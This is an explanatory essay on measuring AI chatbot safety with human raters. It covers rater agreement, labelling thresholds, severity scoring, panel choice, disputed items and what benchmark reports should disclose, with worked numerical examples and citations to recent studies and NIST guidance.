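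Reliability is necessary for validity because a benchmark with zero reliability would have an observed correlation of zero with any other measure, however good the idea behind it. It isn't sufficient because even two perfectly reliable measures may have a true correlation of zero.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.44 by √0.4 recovers the true correlation of 0.70, which can stop an evaluator from dismissing a useful benchmark. But the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the same people rated the benchmark replies and decided which user reports were justified, their leanings could affect both measures and make the observed correlation too high.

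A low alpha, which means that raters agree poorly about individual replies, doesn't by itself make a benchmark invalid. The relevant reliability is that of the chatbots' scores, which can still be high. Suppose the scores have a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the chatbots' true unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of the scores is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only half a point, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20. The same raters, working equally well, can therefore rank very different chatbots reliably but similar ones unreliably.

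### When the benchmark measures a spread of opinion

Some evaluators want to know what share of the public would find an image harmful. If public opinion is divided, raters should disagree, and perfect agreement would suggest a flaw in the evaluation.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of images that 30%, 50% and 70% of the public would call harmful. Even if every rater answers carefully, Fleiss' kappa will be only about 0.11, which is usually described as "slight" agreement. But if two separate panels of 100 people rate the images, the shares calling each image harmful will correlate at about 0.92 between panels. The benchmark can therefore reliably estimate the share of the public that would call an image harmful, even though one rater's answer is a poor guide to another's.

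The result a benchmark reports still has to be reliable. When that result is a spread of opinion, it is reliable if a second panel from the same population would produce a similar spread, even if individual raters disagree with each other.

Different panels can produce the same split in ratings and still misstate public opinion. Suppose 10% of the public would call an image harmful, and a tenth of the raters answer yes or no at random. About 14% of the panel's ratings will be "harmful", as will about 14% in any other panel with the same share of careless raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, therefore separate lasting differences in how people interpret an item from errors and from the effects of forcing people to choose a single answer.

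### Majority votes and thresholds

Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 replies. Chatbot A gives 100 replies that 40% of people would call unsafe, and chatbot B gives 50 that 60% would call unsafe. Nobody objects to the rest. With a very large panel, the results depend on the rule for combining ratings:

| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if more than half object | 0% | 5% | A |
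| Unsafe if at least a third object | 10% | 5% | B |
| Average share of raters who object | 4% | 3% | B |

Majority vote gives the same label to a reply that offends 40% of people and one that offends nobody. Whether that is acceptable depends on the product and can't be determined from the ratings alone. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff, the share of raters needed to apply a label, a policy decision. For Civil Comments, a widely used collection of online comments, the cutoff for "toxic" was half of the raters.

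With only five raters per reply, about 32% of A's disputed replies and 68% of B's would get at least three "unsafe" votes, so the expected unsafe rates would be 3.2% for A and 3.4% for B. The large difference between A and B under the evaluator's majority rule almost disappears because the panels are too small to apply the rule accurately.

### Yes-or-no questions

A rater who thinks that both "safe" and "unsafe" are reasonable answers usually has to pick one. Suppose 30% of raters consider a reply clearly unsafe, 40% consider it clearly safe, and 30% could defend either answer. If four in five of this last group choose "unsafe", 54% of the panel will flag the reply. If only one in five do, 36% will, and the majority label becomes "safe" even though the raters' views of the reply are the same.

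When more than one rating of a reply is reasonable, an automated judge may interpret the reply as people do but choose a different rating. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, would show which replies are affected.

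Pass/fail scoring also hides how serious a failure is. Of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' January 2026 review, 79% rely mainly or wholly on it. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity give a principled reason for the levels.

Suppose model A has 40 failures, all missing disclaimers, while model B has 20, of which 15 are missing disclaimers and five are working instructions for a weapon. B has half as many failures, but it is worse if one set of weapon instructions counts for more than five missing disclaimers, as most people would probably say it does.

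The best argument for pass/fail scoring is that raters tend to agree less about how harmful a reply is than about whether it fails. Switching to pass/fail may therefore improve reliability but reduce construct validity, because the score no longer reflects the severity of harm, which most people consider part of safety. A reasonable compromise is to have raters decide whether each reply fails, then grade the severity of only the failures.

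### The choice of panel

Changing the panel can also change the ranking. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each chat with two anonymous models at once and choose the better one on several criteria. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

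Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise would affect political and ethnic groups too, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered so much more. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that panels matter.

These were mostly judgements of general quality. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. They chose their own topics, and an ordinary conversation about travel or homework gives a model few chances to be unsafe. The age differences therefore may not apply to safety rankings, which need prompts that test for harm.

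Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data. That makes the overall ranking more representative of the two countries, but a company whose users are mostly teenagers or pensioners would still need the results for those users.

### Dropping disputed items

Evaluators sometimes remove items that raters disagree on, on the grounds that these items have no clear label. Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts, raters disagree on 60 of them, and the evaluators have a provisional label for every reply.

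| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 140 clear prompts | 14 | 10 |
| Failures on 60 disputed prompts | 6 | 30 |
| Unsafe rate without disputed prompts | 10% | 7.1% |
| Unsafe rate with disputed prompts | 10% | 20% |

A looks safer than B when the disputed prompts are included, but dropping them reverses the ranking because it removes three-quarters of B's failures and less than a third of A's.

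A still looks safer if failures on disputed prompts are given less weight because they are less certain, as long as each counts for more than a sixth of a failure on a clear prompt. The evidence for B is also weaker. If the prompts are independent, B's lead on the clear prompts is 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.3, so it could easily be chance. A's lead on the full set is 10 points with a standard error of about 3.5.

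The full set can also be wrong, because the evaluators may have included a larger share of disputed prompts than users would send. B fails on half of the disputed prompts and A on a tenth. If disputed prompts made up less than about 7% of real use, B would have the lower unsafe rate overall. Evaluators who deliberately collect difficult cases should therefore report results for clear and disputed prompts separately and, if they can estimate how common each kind is in real use, weight the results accordingly.

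Disagreement may also depend on the model. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, raters often differed by only one point on a five-point harm scale when judging some models' replies, but agreed more closely on other models' replies. Removing every disputed reply would then leave each model with a different set of prompts. It is fairer to decide which prompts are disputed before seeing the results and to remove the same ones for every model.

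Removing items from a benchmark is sometimes justified. For *HateCheck* (2020), a test of hate-speech detectors, five annotators labelled each of 3,901 short cases. In only 22 cases did fewer than four of them agree with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total, because removing only the 22 would have left hate against some groups underrepresented. The test was meant to contain unambiguous examples, and the researchers reported what they removed. A benchmark meant to measure safety in general has less reason to leave out difficult cases.

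Systems often do worst on the items that raters dispute. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language classifiers performed much worse on texts that divided annotators, and the best F1 score in one comparison on such texts was 0.574. The paper warns that leaving these texts out of a test can make a classifier look good only because the test is easy. The mix of items also matters for reasons other than rater disagreement. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that model rankings on LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, varied substantially between categories of prompt.

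It is unclear how often safety benchmarks drop disputed items. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues as finding that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often excluding borderline cases that fell below a minimum level of agreement. This goes further than the review, which reports that 94% acknowledged some kind of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues count random variation in a model's replies and the choice of test data as sources of uncertainty, along with disagreement between raters. They mention voting and agreement statistics as common remedies, but they did not code whether benchmarks excluded borderline items.

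### A defect or a property of safety

Li and colleagues also interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One, an industry specialist in evaluation methods, called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity" and wanted the field to work harder on it. Another, who builds mental-health benchmarks, described using repeated training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of rating to get clinicians to agree. Both treated low agreement as a defect to overcome. A third developer, who works on pluralism, considered low agreement a property of safety, because the stereotypes that matter in a Western country may differ from those that matter elsewhere. This developer thought a good benchmark should cover the whole range of perspectives.

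The case for treating disagreement as a defect is strongest when decisions depend on a benchmark. If a regulator blocks a chatbot because of its unsafe rate, the company can fairly expect that another competent panel would have reached a similar result. The large effect of detailed guidelines on ratings of hateful tweets suggests that much disagreement is also avoidable. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that if many items have several reasonable answers, a model trained on the benchmark's data can learn to predict the most common answer and outscore individual people who answer honestly. The model then appears superhuman even though it doesn't understand the texts better than they do.

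The case against training raters until they agree is strongest when a product serves people with different ideas of harm. Such training could make the benchmark look more precise while removing the objections of the people most likely to be hurt. In one study that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. A single label would have had to reflect one group's standard or a compromise between them.

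Disagreement among raters is mostly a defect in the data when they apply a written policy, and mostly a finding when they give their own opinions. The view that disagreement is error therefore conflicts less with the view that it is information if the benchmark's documentation specifies which of these tasks the raters were given.

No panel includes everyone, so developers who want to cover every perspective must still choose a population and say why. The sample of five developers, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, can illustrate the two positions but can't show how common either is.

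The interviews also suggest that published benchmarks lose external validity with age. All five developers knew that harmful content and ideas of harm change, and one mentioned a recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Human labels collected three years ago may therefore be perfectly reliable but reflect a standard that few people still hold. Yet only one developer regularly updated a benchmark, giving each dataset an estimated expiry date. Developers in industry said they assessed their own products with user logs, user feedback and attempts to provoke failures rather than published benchmarks.

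### What a report should contain

Individual ratings are the most useful thing evaluators can publish, along with a code for each rater, the order in which that person rated the items and any "unsure" answers. Readers can then try another threshold, restore disputed items or estimate how much raters differ in severity, none of which they can do with majority labels alone.

Evaluators should also describe how they recruited the raters, where the raters lived, what training and instructions they gave them, and how many people they excluded and why. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask for raters' demographics and for measures that preserve the variation in subjective labels. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to state whose values define harm, such as those of experts, policymakers or affected communities.

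Researchers should report agreement for each type of harm, because an overall figure can hide the categories where labels are weakest. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the best automated judge matched human raters 78% of the time on child sexual abuse material, while no judge reached 60% on self-harm. Researchers should also report agreement separately for borderline items. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two experts rated 158 representative outputs and 40 borderline ones. The 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 for the representative outputs and 0.57 to 0.91 for the borderline ones. Reporting both intervals lets readers see that 40 outputs are too few to show whether the experts agreed less on borderline cases.

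A benchmark's main score needs an interval that reflects both the limited number of items and the limited number of raters. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. AIR 2024 reports refusal rates without confidence intervals, and the kappa of 0.86 between its automated judge and human labels can't replace them. Yu and colleagues found that AIR 2024 fully met only seven of the 37 items on their checklist.

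Evaluators should show whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the method, such as using a different threshold or including disputed items. They should state their main rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that favours a particular model.

Official guidance covers only part of this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. It acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment letter from researchers at Princeton, describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divides them into setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

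A second NIST report, AI 800-3, is more directly useful for calculating uncertainty. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using generalised linear mixed models, which split the variation in scores into separate sources. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so they don't need raters to decide what is harmful. But an evaluator could add a term for raters to the same kind of statistical model to get an interval that accounts for variation across both items and raters.

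Other guidance deals with external validity. NIST (2025) describes field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, lists studies that measure whether AI helps people carry out a task better than they already could. For dangerous instructions, such a study would measure something closer to actual harm than a rater's impression that a reply looks useful. There doesn't seem to be an official standard for reporting disagreement between human safety raters.

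### Cost, privacy and the need for one decision

Publishing existing ratings costs little, but collecting enough of them can be expensive. If two people rate the same 300 replies, spread evenly over 12 types of harm, each type has only 25 replies. An agreement rate of 80% on 25 replies has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so most differences between types would be impossible to interpret. An evaluator with a small budget should focus on the two or three types that matter most for the product and rate enough replies for each.

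Privacy is a more serious objection to publishing individual ratings. A person's answers about sexual images or self-harm can be revealing, and a combination of age, gender, ethnicity and country may identify someone in a small panel. Replacing names with random codes helps, but all of one person's answers and comments remain linked. Evaluators can publish broad demographic categories, remove comments containing personal details, and give the full data only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. If even that is too risky, they can publish the number of raters who chose each answer for each item, along with their estimate of the variance between raters. Raters should know before they start which of their answers will be published.

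Companies and regulators don't need a single label for every reply to make the single release decision they say they need. For instance, a company could decide in advance that a reply counts as unsafe if a third of raters object, or if most raters in any sufficiently large group do, and release the model only if the unsafe rate is below a set limit. If the company also publishes the spread of ratings, other people can see what it chose to tolerate.

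If a different but equally defensible choice by the evaluators changes the preferred model from A to B, the benchmark hasn't established which is safer. The company still has to choose a model, but it should explain why it prefers one kind of failure to another rather than cite the ranking as its reason.
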